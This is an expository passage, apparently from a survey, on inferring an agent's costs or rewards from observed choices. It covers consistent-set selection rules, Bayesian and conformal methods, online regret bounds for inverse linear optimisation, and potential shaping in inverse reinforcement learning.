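One argument for choosing the incenter of the consistent set C is that the practical problem is usually error in the data rather than an adversary. Each flat side of C comes from comparing an observed action with an alternative, so an error in the data tilts or shifts a side. The incenter is the parameter that can tolerate the largest such change and still remain consistent.

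It is also easier to compute. If θ has length one, the sine of its angle to the side that comes from alternative z is θ·(z − x)/‖z − x‖. The observer therefore wants the largest r for which

θ·(z − x) ≥ r‖z − x‖ for every feasible z.

Requiring θ to have length one makes this problem nonconvex, but rescaling removes that requirement. Dividing θ by r gives a vector of length 1/r that satisfies the inequalities with a margin of one, so the largest r gives the shortest such vector. Finding this vector is the convex margin problem that Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues use to exclude the zero parameter.

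For (3,1), the comparisons with (6,0) and (0,4) require 3θ₁ − θ₂ ≥ √10 and θ₂ − θ₁ ≥ √2. The shortest vector that satisfies both is about (2.29, 3.70), which normalises to t = 0.38. The circumcenter gives the same parameter because in two dimensions both rules bisect the wedge of consistent parameters.

The convex version has no solution if C has no interior, as when the agent chooses a point in the middle of an edge. If C has an interior, the chosen action never ties with another under the incenter, so the rule is always wrong about an agent who is indifferent between actions.

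Both rules also depend on the units of measurement, because angles do. If the observer records method 1 in hours and method 2 in minutes, halving the angle gives t = 0.33 once the burdens are converted back to hours. If the units are swapped, it gives t = 0.40. None of these values is more correct than the others, so an observer who uses either rule should first choose units in which equal errors are about equally likely or equally harmful.

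### How the rules differ in a triangle

With three methods, the consistent set can be a solid cone, and a flat cut across it gives a polygon whose edges represent ties. If the cone is narrow, distances in the cut are nearly proportional to angles. So if the cut is a triangle with corners (0,0), (4,0) and (0,3), the circumcenter corresponds to the centre of the smallest circle covering the triangle, and the incenter to the centre of the largest circle inside it.

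| Rule | Point chosen | Distance to farthest corner | Distance to nearest edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest to a guess of (4,3) | (2.56, 1.08) | 3.20 | 0 |
| Circumcenter | (2, 1.5) | 2.50 | 0 |
| Incenter | (1, 1) | 3.16 | 1 |
| Average of all points | (1.33, 1) | 2.85 | 0.80 |

The circumcenter has the best worst case, but it lies on the longest edge, so it makes two actions tie. Besbes and colleagues give an example of a cone where the same thing happens, and show that using the rule repeatedly can then keep losing utility while revealing almost nothing new. The incenter avoids ties, but its distance to the farthest corner is about the same as that of the parameter nearest to the guess. The average of all points is a compromise between the circumcenter and the incenter.

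### Records that no parameter fits

To extend the incenter to inconsistent records, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues allow each record to violate the margin and penalise the violation. With linear costs, the augmented suboptimality loss of θ on a record y is

max { θ·(y − z) + ‖y − z‖ : z feasible }.

This loss adds a distance term to the ordinary suboptimality loss, so θ has zero loss only if every alternative is worse than y by at least its distance from y. The zero parameter no longer fits every observation, since its loss on (3,1) is 8.6, the distance to the farthest feasible split, (8,8). The observer minimises the average loss plus a penalty on the length of θ. This problem is convex because the loss is a maximum of functions that are linear in θ. An infeasible record can make the loss negative, so Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues suggest replacing negative values with zero.

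The suboptimality loss is easier to minimise than the quantity behind the circumcenter, which is the utility the agent would lose, measured by the true parameter, if the observer acted on θ. That quantity depends on the unknown true parameter and is not convex in θ. The suboptimality loss instead uses the candidate θ to score the agent's own action, which the observer has seen.

In Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated consumer chose which of six products to buy under four constraints. They drew ten true cost vectors at random and gave each method up to 100 exact choices. They also tested versions of the incenter and circumcenter that use elliptical cones, which fit elongated sets better than circular ones. The incenter and both elliptical versions were about equally accurate. They were clearly better at recovering the costs and predicting new choices than the ordinary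 circumcenter, Wang's cutting-plane method, the decision loss and an arbitrary consistent parameter.

| Method | Computing time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary consistent parameter | 69 |
| Incenter | 98 |
| Cutting planes | 206 |
| Decision loss | 236 |
| Elliptical incenter | 915 |
| Circumcenter | 1,323 |
| Elliptical circumcenter | 1,345 |

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues suggest that the accurate methods did well because they choose parameters in the interior of the consistent set. This is plausible, but the test favours such methods. Its cost vectors are drawn uniformly at random, so they almost never produce ties, and it measures average accuracy, which the circumcenter isn't designed to optimise.

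In a second experiment, the consumer's costs varied slightly between choices, so probably no single vector fitted all the choices. The augmented loss and its elliptical version were the most accurate. The augmented loss took 241 seconds, compared with 230 for the ordinary suboptimality loss and 6,192 for the decision loss. A third experiment used six yes-or-no variables and six continuous ones. Applying the margin only to the yes-or-no variables took 694 seconds, while applying it to all twelve took 7,060 and was only slightly more accurate.

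### Posterior distributions

A Bayesian observer assigns probabilities to the parameters instead of choosing one. The observer starts with a prior distribution over θ and updates it in proportion to how likely each θ makes the records. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* does this with a hierarchical model, in which an unobserved step connects the parameter to the record. The paper considers two places where errors can enter:

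- The agent chooses the best action for θ, and the observer records it with random error.
- The agent's parameter varies randomly around θ from one choice to the next, and the observer records the resulting optimal actions exactly.

Neither model gives a simple formula for the posterior, so the paper samples from it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. In the model with errors in the record, the algorithm proposes a random change to the current θ, solves the agent's problem in every context for the new value, and computes the probability of the records under that value. With a uniform prior and symmetric proposals, it always accepts a change that makes the records more probable, and accepts one that makes them half as probable with probability one half. If it rejects a change, it keeps the current θ. After many repetitions, the values it visits follow the posterior distribution.

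When the parameter varies, a faster algorithm first solves one inverse problem per record to find a parameter that explains the recorded choice. It then treats these parameters as scattered observations of θ and needs no further optimisation. But if many parameters explain a choice, the algorithm still has to select one. According to the paper, this should matter less as the contexts become more varied.

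To construct a 95 per cent credible region, the paper finds the average direction of the samples and fits an ellipse that contains 95 per cent of them. It tested these regions on simulated problems with 20 variables, with 100 runs per setting. The regions contained the true parameter in 93 to 99 per cent of runs, about what chance variation around 95 would produce. With linear constraints and the lower of two levels of recording error, the typical angle between the samples and their average fell from 43 degrees with 50 records to 3 degrees with 1,000. With a curved feasible set, where each action would identify θ if recorded exactly, the angle was already 11 degrees with 50 records. The first algorithm took over 22 hours on the 1,000-record linear problem, while the second took about 11 minutes on its own version of the problem.

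These results hold when the model of errors is right, because each data set was generated from the model then fitted to it. They also depend on varied contexts. If the observer sees only (3,1), without error, every t between 1/4 and 1/2 makes the record equally likely, so the posterior is the prior restricted to that interval. A uniform prior on t gives a posterior mean of 0.375. A normal prior centred on a guess of 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.1, gives a posterior that peaks at 1/2, the consistent value nearest to the guess. Its mean is 0.46, inside the interval, because the mean takes the other values into account.

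With recording errors and linear constraints, the paper's posterior is flat across all parameters that lead to the same actions and jumps at the ties. If the agent's parameter varies instead, the posterior is smooth even in linear problems. For example, if t varies around 0.48, it will often rise above 1/2 and the agent will choose (0,4), but this will rarely happen if t varies around 0.35. As in the logit model, how often the agent chooses each action is informative about t only if the observer has the right model of the variation.

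### Keeping the whole set

An observer who needs an action rather than a parameter can look for an action that does reasonably well for every consistent θ. In the one-requirement task with a = 2 and t between 1/4 and 1/2, the burden can be as high as 1 with method 1 alone and 0.75 with method 2 alone. Spending two-thirds of an hour on each method meets the requirement with a burden of 0.67 whatever t is, and no other plan has a lower worst-case burden.

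The choice of normalisation now affects which plan is best, because the observer is comparing costs across different parameters. If the parameters have length one instead of summing to one, the best plan by the same criterion is 0.4 hours of method 1 and 0.8 hours of method 2.

Lin, Delage and Chan (2024), in *Conformal Inverse Optimization*, apply this idea to recommendations based on many people's choices. Each person perceives a true parameter slightly wrongly. A driver, for instance, may misjudge travel times. They aim to recommend actions that are good under the true parameter and also seem good to the people who receive them.

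A single estimate can perform very badly in the one-requirement task when some limits on hours are added. Suppose the two methods are in fact equally burdensome per hour and a is greater than 1, so method 2 is best. People's perceptions vary widely, so some choose method 1 and others choose method 2. Only the boundary value t = 1/(1 + a) makes both choices optimal, so with enough data, minimising the suboptimality loss almost surely gives this value. Under this estimate, every mixture of the two choices is optimal. If the solver picks one at random, the average excess cost is 3.18 when a = 10 and 35 when a = 100, while the best action itself costs only 0.71.

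Their remedy is to put a set of parameters around the estimate and use conformal prediction, a general method for calibrating prediction sets, to decide how large to make it:

1. Split the records into a training set and a validation set, and estimate θ from the training set by any method.
2. For each validation record, find the smallest angle between the estimate and a parameter that makes the recorded action optimal.
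3. Choose an angle α that is at least as large as most of these angles. With 99 validation records and a target of 90 per cent, α is the 90th smallest.
4. Recommend the action with the lowest worst-case cost over all parameters within α of the estimate.

If the next person comes from the same population, their angle is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. There is therefore at least a 90 per cent chance that the set contains a parameter that explains the next person's choice. This holds even if the estimate is inaccurate, though a poor estimate leads to a large set and a cautious recommendation. The set isn't guaranteed to contain the true parameter.

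In the example with a = 10, the worst-case criterion reduces the excess cost from 3.18 to about 0.06. Lin and colleagues report zero, which is correct if the recommendation has to be a corner. In simulations with 1,000 people, their method reduced the average excess cost by 20 to 30 per cent for shortest paths and by 40 to 57 per cent for packing items under a budget. The reductions were between 13 and 23 per cent when measured by people's own perceptions. Each shortest-path recommendation took 0.63 seconds to compute instead of 0.01. The method had no advantage with only 160 records, which were too few for both estimation and calibration to be done well.

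### Explaining, predicting and recommending

An observer who wants to explain the agent's behaviour should usually report the whole consistent set. After seeing (3,1), the observer can say that an hour of method 2 is at least as burdensome to the agent as an hour of method 1, and at most three times as burdensome. Reporting t = 0.38 would suggest a precision that comes from the selection rule rather than from the observed action. A posterior is also suitable if the observer states the prior and shows how a different prior would change the conclusions.

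For prediction, the incenter or a posterior average is usually a better choice than a boundary value, but a boundary value can be better when the observer has a trustworthy guess of the parameter. Suppose the next context is the one-requirement task with a = 1.2, where agents with t above 0.45 use method 2. The incenter predicts method 1, which has an 82 per cent chance of being right under a uniform prior. But under the normal prior centred on 0.7, the agent has a 69 per cent chance of using method 2. An observer with good grounds for that prior should therefore predict method 2, as the nearest-parameter rule does.

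For recommendations, the best rule depends on whether the observer knows the context in advance. If so, the observer can compare actions directly across the consistent set, or across a calibrated set if the records are noisy. An observer who must commit to one parameter before seeing the context gets the best worst-case guarantee from the circumcenter. The incenter is much easier to compute, and is probably the better choice if nobody is choosing the contexts to exploit the observer's mistakes.

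## Learning from a sequence of choices: good predictions without a known parameter

Sometimes an observer has to act on an estimate while still learning. Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms*, describe a map service that recommends a route, sees which route the driver takes, and uses this to improve its next recommendation. The recommendations only have to be about as good for the driver as the driver's own choices, so the service doesn't have to know exactly how the driver weighs travel time against the number of turns.

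The standard version of the problem has linear costs and runs for T rounds. In round k:

1. A feasible set appears.
2. The observer recommends an action zₖ from it.
3. The observer sees the agent's optimal action xₖ.

The observer never sees the true parameter θ*, or how much worse the recommendation was. The regret is the total utility that the agent would lose by following the recommendations:

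regret = θ*·(z₁ − x₁) + … + θ*·(z_T − x_T).

No term is negative, because xₖ has the lowest true cost. If the observer recommends a different action with the same true cost, the regret for that round is zero, even though the observer failed to predict the agent's action. Most of the results below also hold when an adversary picks the feasible sets after seeing everything that has happened so far.

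### Why regret can be small when the parameter is unknown

In the one-requirement task, the agent chooses between a hours of method 1 and one hour of method 2, and the two tie when t = 1/(1 + a). Suppose the observer's estimate of t is s. The recommendation is wrong only if 1/(1 + a) lies between s and t, and the regret is then at most (1 + a)|s − t|. If t = 0.4 and s = 0.41, the recommendation is wrong only if a is between about 1.44 and 1.5, and the regret is at most 0.025.

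Larger errors can also be harmless. If a is always a whole number, an observer who believes that t = 0.45 will never recommend a wrong action to an agent with t = 0.4. *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization* (Bärmann, Martin and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme example in which the agent cares only about the second of two quantities and the first is zero in every feasible action. An observer who puts 99 per cent of the weight on the first quantity still recommends an optimal action every time.

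An error in the estimated parameter can cause a large loss only when the best action under the estimate clearly differs in value from the best action under the true parameter. In that case the agent's choice shows that the estimate is wrong, so an observer who learns from each such choice can't keep making the same serious mistake.

### Bounding a loss that the observer can't see

Suppose the observer keeps an estimate θₖ and recommends the action that is best for it. The suboptimality loss of θₖ on the agent's action is θₖ·(xₖ − zₖ), which the observer can calculate. Adding the regret for the round gives

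θₖ·(xₖ − zₖ) + θ*·(zₖ − xₖ) = (θₖ − θ*)·(xₖ − zₖ).

The right-hand side is the inner product of the error in the parameter and the error in the action. Both terms on the left are nonnegative, because zₖ is optimal for θₖ and xₖ is optimal for θ*. Any upper bound on the right-hand side is therefore also an upper bound on the regret.

For example, suppose a = 1, t = 0.4 and the observer's estimate is 0.6. The observer recommends method 2 and the agent uses method 1. Under the true parameter, the recommendation costs 0.6 and the agent's action costs 0.4, so the recommendation loses 0.2. Under the estimate, the two costs are swapped, so the agent's action loses 0.2. The two losses add up to 0.4, which equals (0.2, −0.2)·(1, −1).

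Bärmann and colleagues use this identity to turn the problem into one that online gradient descent can solve. The vector xₖ − zₖ is a subgradient of the suboptimality loss at θₖ, so the observer takes a small step in the opposite direction:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η(xₖ − zₖ),

where η is the step size. If the agent spends more hours on method 1 than the observer recommended, the observer lowers the estimated burden of method 1. In the example, a step size of 0.05 changes the estimated burdens from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.55, 0.45). If a step leaves the set of allowed parameters, the observer moves to the nearest allowed one. When that set is convex, this never increases the distance to θ*.

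To bound the regret, let eₖ be the right-hand side of the identity. Expanding the square gives

‖θₖ₊₁ − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θₖ − θ*‖² − 2ηeₖ + η²‖xₖ − zₖ‖².

Suppose the first estimate is at most D from θ*, and no two feasible actions are more than L apart. Adding the inequalities for all T rounds cancels the intermediate distances and leaves

e₁ + … + e_T ≤ D²/(2η) + ηTL²/2.

With η = D/(L√T), the right-hand side is DL√T, so the regret is at most DL√T and the average regret per round falls to zero as T grows. The proof does not require θₖ to approach θ*, and it holds for any feasible sets on which the observer can solve the agent's problem, including sets of whole-number actions.

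If the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, the method of Bärmann and colleagues can also use the multiplicative weights algorithm, which scales each weight up or down instead of adding to it. Its bound grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of weights.

### From √T to log T

A bound of order √T still allows the total loss to grow without limit. The observer can do better by using the fact that all the agent's choices come from the same parameter. Suppose that in the one-requirement task a never exceeds 3, and the observer always uses the midpoint of the consistent interval as the estimate. After a mistake, the true value must lie on the far side of the threshold from the midpoint, so the interval shrinks by at least half. The mistake adds at most (1 + 3) times half the old width to the regret. If the interval starts with width 1, the total regret is at most 4 × (1/2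 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 4, however many rounds there are.

Learning from a sequence of choices is harder with more parameters, because the set of parameter values consistent with those choices can become long and thin, and halving its volume may hardly shorten it. Besbes and colleagues enclose this set in an ellipsoidal cone and use the cone's circumcenter as the estimate. They update the cone only after rounds whose regret could have exceeded a small threshold. They choose the threshold so that the other rounds add at most d to the total regret, where d is the number of parameters. Their bound on total regret over T rounds is of order d⁴ log T.

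Gollapudi and colleagues use the centre of gravity instead. Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centre of gravity of a convex set leaves at least 37 per cent of the volume on each side. To deal with thin sets, they add a margin of width 1/T around the consistent set and take the centre of gravity of the enlarged set. Rounds with a very small loss add little to the total loss, and every other round removes a constant fraction of the enlarged volume. This volume can't fall below the volume of a ball of radius 1/T, which is T⁻ᵈ times the volume of a unit ball, so the number of rounds with a larger loss is at most of order d log T.

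The set gains sides as choices accumulate, which makes its centre slow to compute. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, get the same d log T bound without keeping the set. Their method, the online Newton step, keeps a matrix that records how much it has learned in each direction, and takes longer steps in directions where it has learned less. For a small enough fixed η, it guarantees that the sum of ηeₖ − η²eₖ² over all rounds is at most of order d log T. Since eₖ is nonnegative and bounded, the squared term is at most a fraction of ηeₖ, so the sum of the eₖ is also at most of order d log T. In general online learning eₖ can be negative, so this argument fails and √T is the best possible rate.

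The online Newton step also has to project its estimate back onto the allowed set, which can take about d³ operations. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (2026) removes the projection and keeps the d log T bound. It is unnecessary because rescaling the estimate doesn't change the recommendation.

### Total regret that stays finite

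Gollapudi and colleagues also proved a bound that doesn't depend on T, but it grows exponentially with d. For five years nobody knew whether a bound could be free of T and polynomial in d for arbitrary feasible sets. Dewasurendra (2026) proved such a bound, of order d, in *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations*.

The method takes a weighted vote among candidate parameters. For each level of accuracy ε, it lists enough candidates that at least one is close to the truth. An action is near-optimal for a candidate at that level if it is within ε of the best action under that candidate's costs. The observer recommends the action that is near-optimal for the largest total weight of candidates across all levels. After seeing the agent's choice, the observer deletes every candidate for which that choice was not near-optimal, then doubles the weight of each remaining candidate for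 which the recommendation was not near-optimal.

The total weight never increases, because the recommendation had at least as much approval as the agent's action. But at each level, the candidate close to the truth survives, and its weight doubles whenever the loss exceeds 2ε. Its weight can't exceed the total, so this can't happen often. If losses are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, at most dj rounds have losses above 2⁻ʲ, up to constants. Since the sum of j/2ʲ is finite, the total loss is of order d.

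The number of candidates grows roughly as T raised to a power proportional to d, so the vote is impractical except in special cases, such as problems with a single parameter. The recommended action also may not be optimal for any one parameter value, in which case the observer has a good recommendation but no hypothesis about what the agent wants.

Cai, Gupta and colleagues avoid both problems in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (2026). An AI system using Gemini 3.1 Pro found their main result from an initial prompt, and they verified the proof. The algorithm resembles the online Newton step but changes how quickly the matrix grows. With one parameter, the matrix is a single number h, and the regret bound depends on the sum of 1/h over the rounds. Adding a constant to h in each round makes 1/h shrink like 1/k after k rounds, so the sum over T rounds grows like log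 T. Adding a multiple of √h instead, as Cai and colleagues do, makes 1/h shrink like 1/k², so the sum stays bounded as T grows. With d parameters, this gives a regret of order d. Each round takes about d² operations, plus solving the agent's problem once.

### The square root of d

No method can guarantee a total loss below order √d if θ* and the actions have length at most one. Suppose each of the d weights is 1/√d or −1/√d, with the sign chosen by a fair coin. In round i, the agent can choose one unit or minus one unit of quantity i. The observer learns nothing about this weight from earlier rounds, so it guesses wrong half the time. Each mistake adds a loss of 2/√d, so the expected loss is 1/√d per round and √d after d rounds. Cai and colleagues point out that telling the observer the loss after each mistake wouldn't help, because the observer still has to guess before getting the information.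 Dewasurendra's lower bound of order d is consistent with this, since it allows parameters of length √d.

*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) was the first paper to match this lower bound. Its method compares actions in pairs at many levels of accuracy and draws its recommendation at random from a balanced distribution. The guarantee holds even if the agent sees the recommendation and then breaks ties in the way least helpful to the observer. The method can require a lot of computation, since each round may involve solving the agent's problem (dT)^O(d) times.

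Sakaue asked whether a polynomial-time method could achieve the same rate. The following month, Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026) answered yes in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, with a deterministic method. It builds on the algorithm of Cai and colleagues, in which every update to the matrix permanently shortens later steps in one direction. Because the updates are permanent, each has to be small. The new method cancels an update once the estimate has moved far enough from where the update was made, which allows larger updates. It also works when ties are broken unhelpfully, because the proof requires only that the agent's action be at least as good as the recommendation.

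| Method | Order of regret | Work per round, besides solving the agent's problem once |
|---|---|---|
| Bärmann and colleagues | √T | d |
| Besbes and colleagues | d⁴ log T | polynomial in d and T |
| Gollapudi and colleagues | d log T | polynomial in d and T |
| Sakaue and colleagues | d log T | d² and a projection |
| Dewasurendra | d | exponential in d |
| Cai and colleagues | d | d² |
| Sakaue | √d | exponential in d |
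| Gupta and colleagues | √d | d² log T on average, in the faster version |

The orders omit constants that matter in practice. Sakaue's bound is 2²¹√d, or about 6.6 million for ten parameters. Since each round adds at most 2 to the total, this bound is uninformative for the first 3.3 million rounds. Gupta and colleagues' bound is 12.75√d, or about 40 for ten parameters. Under the same scaling, gradient descent guarantees 2√T if the observer knows T in advance. For ten parameters, that is lower than Gupta and colleagues' bound for up to about 400 rounds. These are all worst-case bounds, so they don't show which method would do best on ordinary data.

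### Finitely many mistakes

If a varies continuously in the one-requirement task, the observer may make infinitely many mistakes, each so close to a tie that the total regret stays finite. But if every mistake adds at least some fixed positive amount to the regret, the number of mistakes is at most the total regret divided by that amount.

*Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) proves that the number of mistakes is finite under a weaker condition. The agent must have a unique best action in every context, and there must be some allowed parameter, not necessarily the true one, under which that action beats every alternative by at least a margin γ in every context.

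The parameter with the margin need not be the true one. Suppose t = 0.499 and a is a whole number from 1 to 10. At a = 1, the true burdens differ by only 0.002. But an agent with t = 0.4 would make the same choices in all ten contexts, and its burdens always differ by at least 0.2. For any t that doesn't produce a tie, some parameter produces the same choices with a margin of at least 1/21. When a varies continuously, there is no such margin, because the threshold can be arbitrarily close to t on either side.

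Kitaoka shows that integer linear problems always have a positive margin if the actions are bounded. The algorithms don't change the estimate after a correct recommendation. The regret bound for the online Newton step with nonnegative weights that sum to one has a factor of d² and grows with the range of the actions. The bound for gradient descent is exponential in d. The newer √d bound is smaller and needs no margin, but by itself it doesn't limit the number of mistakes.

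*Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) instead requires the feasible set to be M-convex. In an M-convex set, one can move between any two actions by exchanging one unit at a time without leaving the set. Examples are the set of all ways to choose exactly m items from a list and the set of all ways to connect a group of towns by roads without forming a loop. An action in such a set is optimal if and only if no single exchange improves it.

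If an agent picks tasks 1 and 2 from a list of four, each must be less burdensome than tasks 3 and 4. The observer can keep a list of these comparisons and use any estimate that agrees with all of them. If the burdens are all different, every mistake reveals at least one new comparison, so the observer makes at most d(d − 1)/2 mistakes, the number of pairs among d tasks.

Oki and Sakaue reduce the regret to order d log d by choosing the estimate more carefully. For comparison, d burdens can be ordered in d! ways, and identifying one ordering by repeated halving takes about d log d steps.

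### When the agent makes mistakes

Most of these results assume that the agent always chooses optimally. Cai and colleagues assume only that the agent's action is at least as good, by the agent's own parameter, as the recommended one. For example, a driver might follow the service's route except when they know a better one. The regret then compares the recommendations with what the agent actually did.

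Gollapudi and colleagues note that an agent who sees one recommendation and always accepts it gives the observer no useful information. In that case, the regret relative to the agent's actions is zero, but the recommendations may be poor. They therefore study a version in which the observer offers several actions and the agent takes an action at least as good as the best of them.

Suppose the agent sometimes does worse than the recommendation, losing total utility C. The method of Cai and colleagues then has regret of order d + C, but the observer must know an upper bound on C in advance. This requirement comes from the quickly shrinking steps that removed the log T, because they let the estimate move only a limited distance in total. If misleading choices push it too far away early on, it may never get back, even if the agent is optimal from then on.

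The method in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) doesn't require knowing Δ, the total utility that the agent loses compared with its own best actions. Its regret relative to the agent's actual choices is of order √d + d^(1/4)√Δ. If the weights are nonnegative and sum to one, this improves to order log(d + 1) + √(Δ log(d + 1)).

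For example, if an agent makes 10,000 choices that are each 0.01 worse than the best, Δ is 100 but √Δ is only 10. The observer's recommendations are then nearly as good in total as the agent's choices, but not necessarily better, so a bound on their regret relative to the best possible actions has to include Δ itself.

For M-convex sets, Oki and Sakaue's algorithm can sometimes detect the agent's mistakes. If the choices imply that task 1 is less burdensome than task 2, task 2 less than task 3, and task 3 less than task 1, at least one choice was wrong. The algorithm then discards its comparisons and starts again. Its regret is of order (C + 1)d log d, where C now stands for the number of suboptimal choices, and it doesn't require C in advance.

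### When the observer chooses the contexts

An observer who can choose the contexts can learn the parameter much faster. Suppose t is between 1/4 and 1/2 and the observer can set a in the one-requirement task. The observer sets a = 5/3 so that 1/(1 + a) equals the interval's midpoint, 3/8. The agent's choice then shows which half of the interval contains t. An agent with t = 0.4 uses method 2, which shows that t is between 3/8 and 1/2, so the observer next tests the midpoint of that interval, 7/16, by setting a = 9/7.

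After ten choices, the interval is about 0.00024 wide. If the thresholds were random and uniform between 1/4 and 1/2, it would take about 2,000 choices to get an interval that narrow on average. No sequence of choices between two methods can guarantee faster progress than halving, but a context with more options can. For instance, one choice from a feasible set with ten suitable corners could narrow the interval to a tenth of its width.

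The later choices are near-ties, as in the search by subsidy, but mistakes in them cause only limited error in the estimates. If the interval has width w when the agent makes its first mistake, all later estimates are still within w of the true value, though the observer will be wrong to think they are more precise than that.

*Online Convex Optimization Perspective for Learning from Dynamically Revealed Preferences* (Chen and Kılınç-Karzan, 2021) reports that Balcan and colleagues studied this kind of learning from queries in 2014 and gave algorithms that recover several classes of utility function exactly. Bisection alone can't determine an arbitrary real number in finitely many steps, but it can find the parameter exactly if the observer knows that it has a simple form. Suppose t is a fraction with a denominator of at most 100. Two different fractions like this differ by more than 1/10,000,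 so twelve choices are enough to reduce the interval between 1/4 and 1/2 to a single candidate, unless a threshold equals t, in which case the observer may have to check both ends of the remaining interval.

Chen and Kılınç-Karzan object that observers often can't choose the contexts. A map service, for example, doesn't decide where its users want to go. Even observers who can choose the contexts may do so for other purposes. A seller who sets prices to maximise profit may settle on a profitable price and learn nothing more about the buyers.

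### Agents who know that someone is watching

The agent may also have a reason to mislead the observer. Chen and Kılınç-Karzan assume it doesn't, which they consider natural when the agent benefits from being understood, as with someone who wants better film recommendations. They contrast this with work by Roth and colleagues (2016) and Dong and colleagues (2018), which treats the interaction as a game where the agent may manipulate its actions to hide information.

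The manager in the original two-method job has this problem when using bisection to find the critical subsidy, which is 0.2 per hour for an agent with t = 0.4. The first offer is 1/6, and the agent honestly declines it by choosing (3,1). The second offer is 1/4, which an honest agent would accept by choosing (6,0), with a burden of 0.9 after the subsidy.

Suppose the agent declines again. The agent loses 0.15 by doing so, because (3,1) has a burden of 1.05 after the subsidy. But the manager now concludes that the critical subsidy is at least 1/4. If the agent accepts every later offer, the search converges to 1/4 instead of 0.2. The agent then earns an extra 0.3 on every later six-hour job, so one such job more than makes up for the 0.15 lost by lying.

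The manager infers that t is about 0.44. The record is consistent with this, because an honest agent with that value would have made the same choices. More offers of the same kind won't expose the error if the agent keeps up the pretence. The manager mistakenly treats each choice as the solution to a separate forward problem, when the agent is still optimising but over the whole sequence of jobs.

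## Behaviour over time: which rewards make a policy optimal

An agent who declines a subsidy today to get a better one tomorrow is solving one problem that spans many days. To infer what such an agent wants, the observer needs a forward problem in which actions affect the agent's later circumstances.

The usual model of behaviour over time is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state s and takes an action a. The probabilities of the next state s′ depend only on s and a. The agent collects a reward, which is the negative of a cost, and tries to maximise the expected discounted total over time. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward k steps away count γᵏ times as much as one now. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action if the agent randomises.

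Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the reward from the policy. The observer knows the transition probabilities and γ. The unknown reward replaces θ and the policy replaces the single action x, so the argmin set becomes the set of optimal policies.

Much of the theory for linear costs carries over because the agent's problem can be written as a linear program, in a standard way described in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025). Each policy has an occupancy measure, which lists how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The possible occupancy measures form a polyhedron, and the total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. The rewards that make a given policy optimal therefore form a convex cone, as before.

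### The condition for a policy to be optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the rewards that make a policy optimal. Suppose the reward depends only on the state. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy, with one row for each current state and one column for each next state. Let Pₐ be the matrix that would apply if the agent took action a in every state. The policy is optimal if and only if

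(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R is the list of rewards, one for each state, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse matrix equals I + γP + γ²P² + …, which adds up the expected discounted visits to each state. Multiplying it by R gives V, the expected total discounted reward from each state onwards under the policy. Multiplying V by P − Pₐ gives the difference between the expected value of the next state under the policy and under action a.

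Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derive the inequality PV ≥ PₐV from the rule that an optimal action maximises the current reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The current reward cancels because the agent gets it whichever action it takes. Comparing single actions is enough, because if a better policy exists, changing the action in some state also improves the current policy.

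A reward of zero in every state always satisfies the condition, and so does any other constant reward.

For example, suppose there are two states, A and B, and the agent can stay in its current state or move to the other. The observed policy moves from A to B and then stays there, so its values are V(B) = R(B) + γV(B) and V(A) = R(A) + γV(B). The condition requires V(B) ≥ V(A), and subtracting the two equations gives V(B) − V(A) = R(B) − R(A). So the observer learns only that B's reward is at least as high as A's, which includes the case where the rewards are equal and every policy is optimal.

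According to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, Ng and Russell chose among the possible rewards by using linear programming to find the one that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this method assigns −1 to A and 1 to B. It excludes the zero reward, but the inferred strength of the preference comes from the rule and the limits, since an agent who barely prefers B would behave the same way.

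### Potential shaping

Rewards for behaviour over time have an ambiguity that is easy to miss, because two rewards can look quite different and still rank all policies in the same way. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in 1999. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the additions sum to

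[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, so the sum depends only on where the agent starts. It therefore changes the total reward of every policy by the same amount, and the optimal policies stay the same. For the same reason, the cost −2xv did not change the optimal way to steer a point along a line.

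In the two-state example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent gets 1 for each step it begins in B and nothing for A. With Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10, shaping turns this into a reward for arriving at B:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0 | 9 |
| B to B | 1 | 0 |
| B to A | 1 | −9 |

Starting from A, moving to B and staying there is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 with the original reward. With the shaped reward, the agent receives the full 9 for the move and nothing afterwards. The original reward is for being at B, while the shaped one is for arriving there, with a penalty for leaving, but an agent's choices will not reveal which reward it has as long as γ = 0.9.

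### Noisy policies and a second agent

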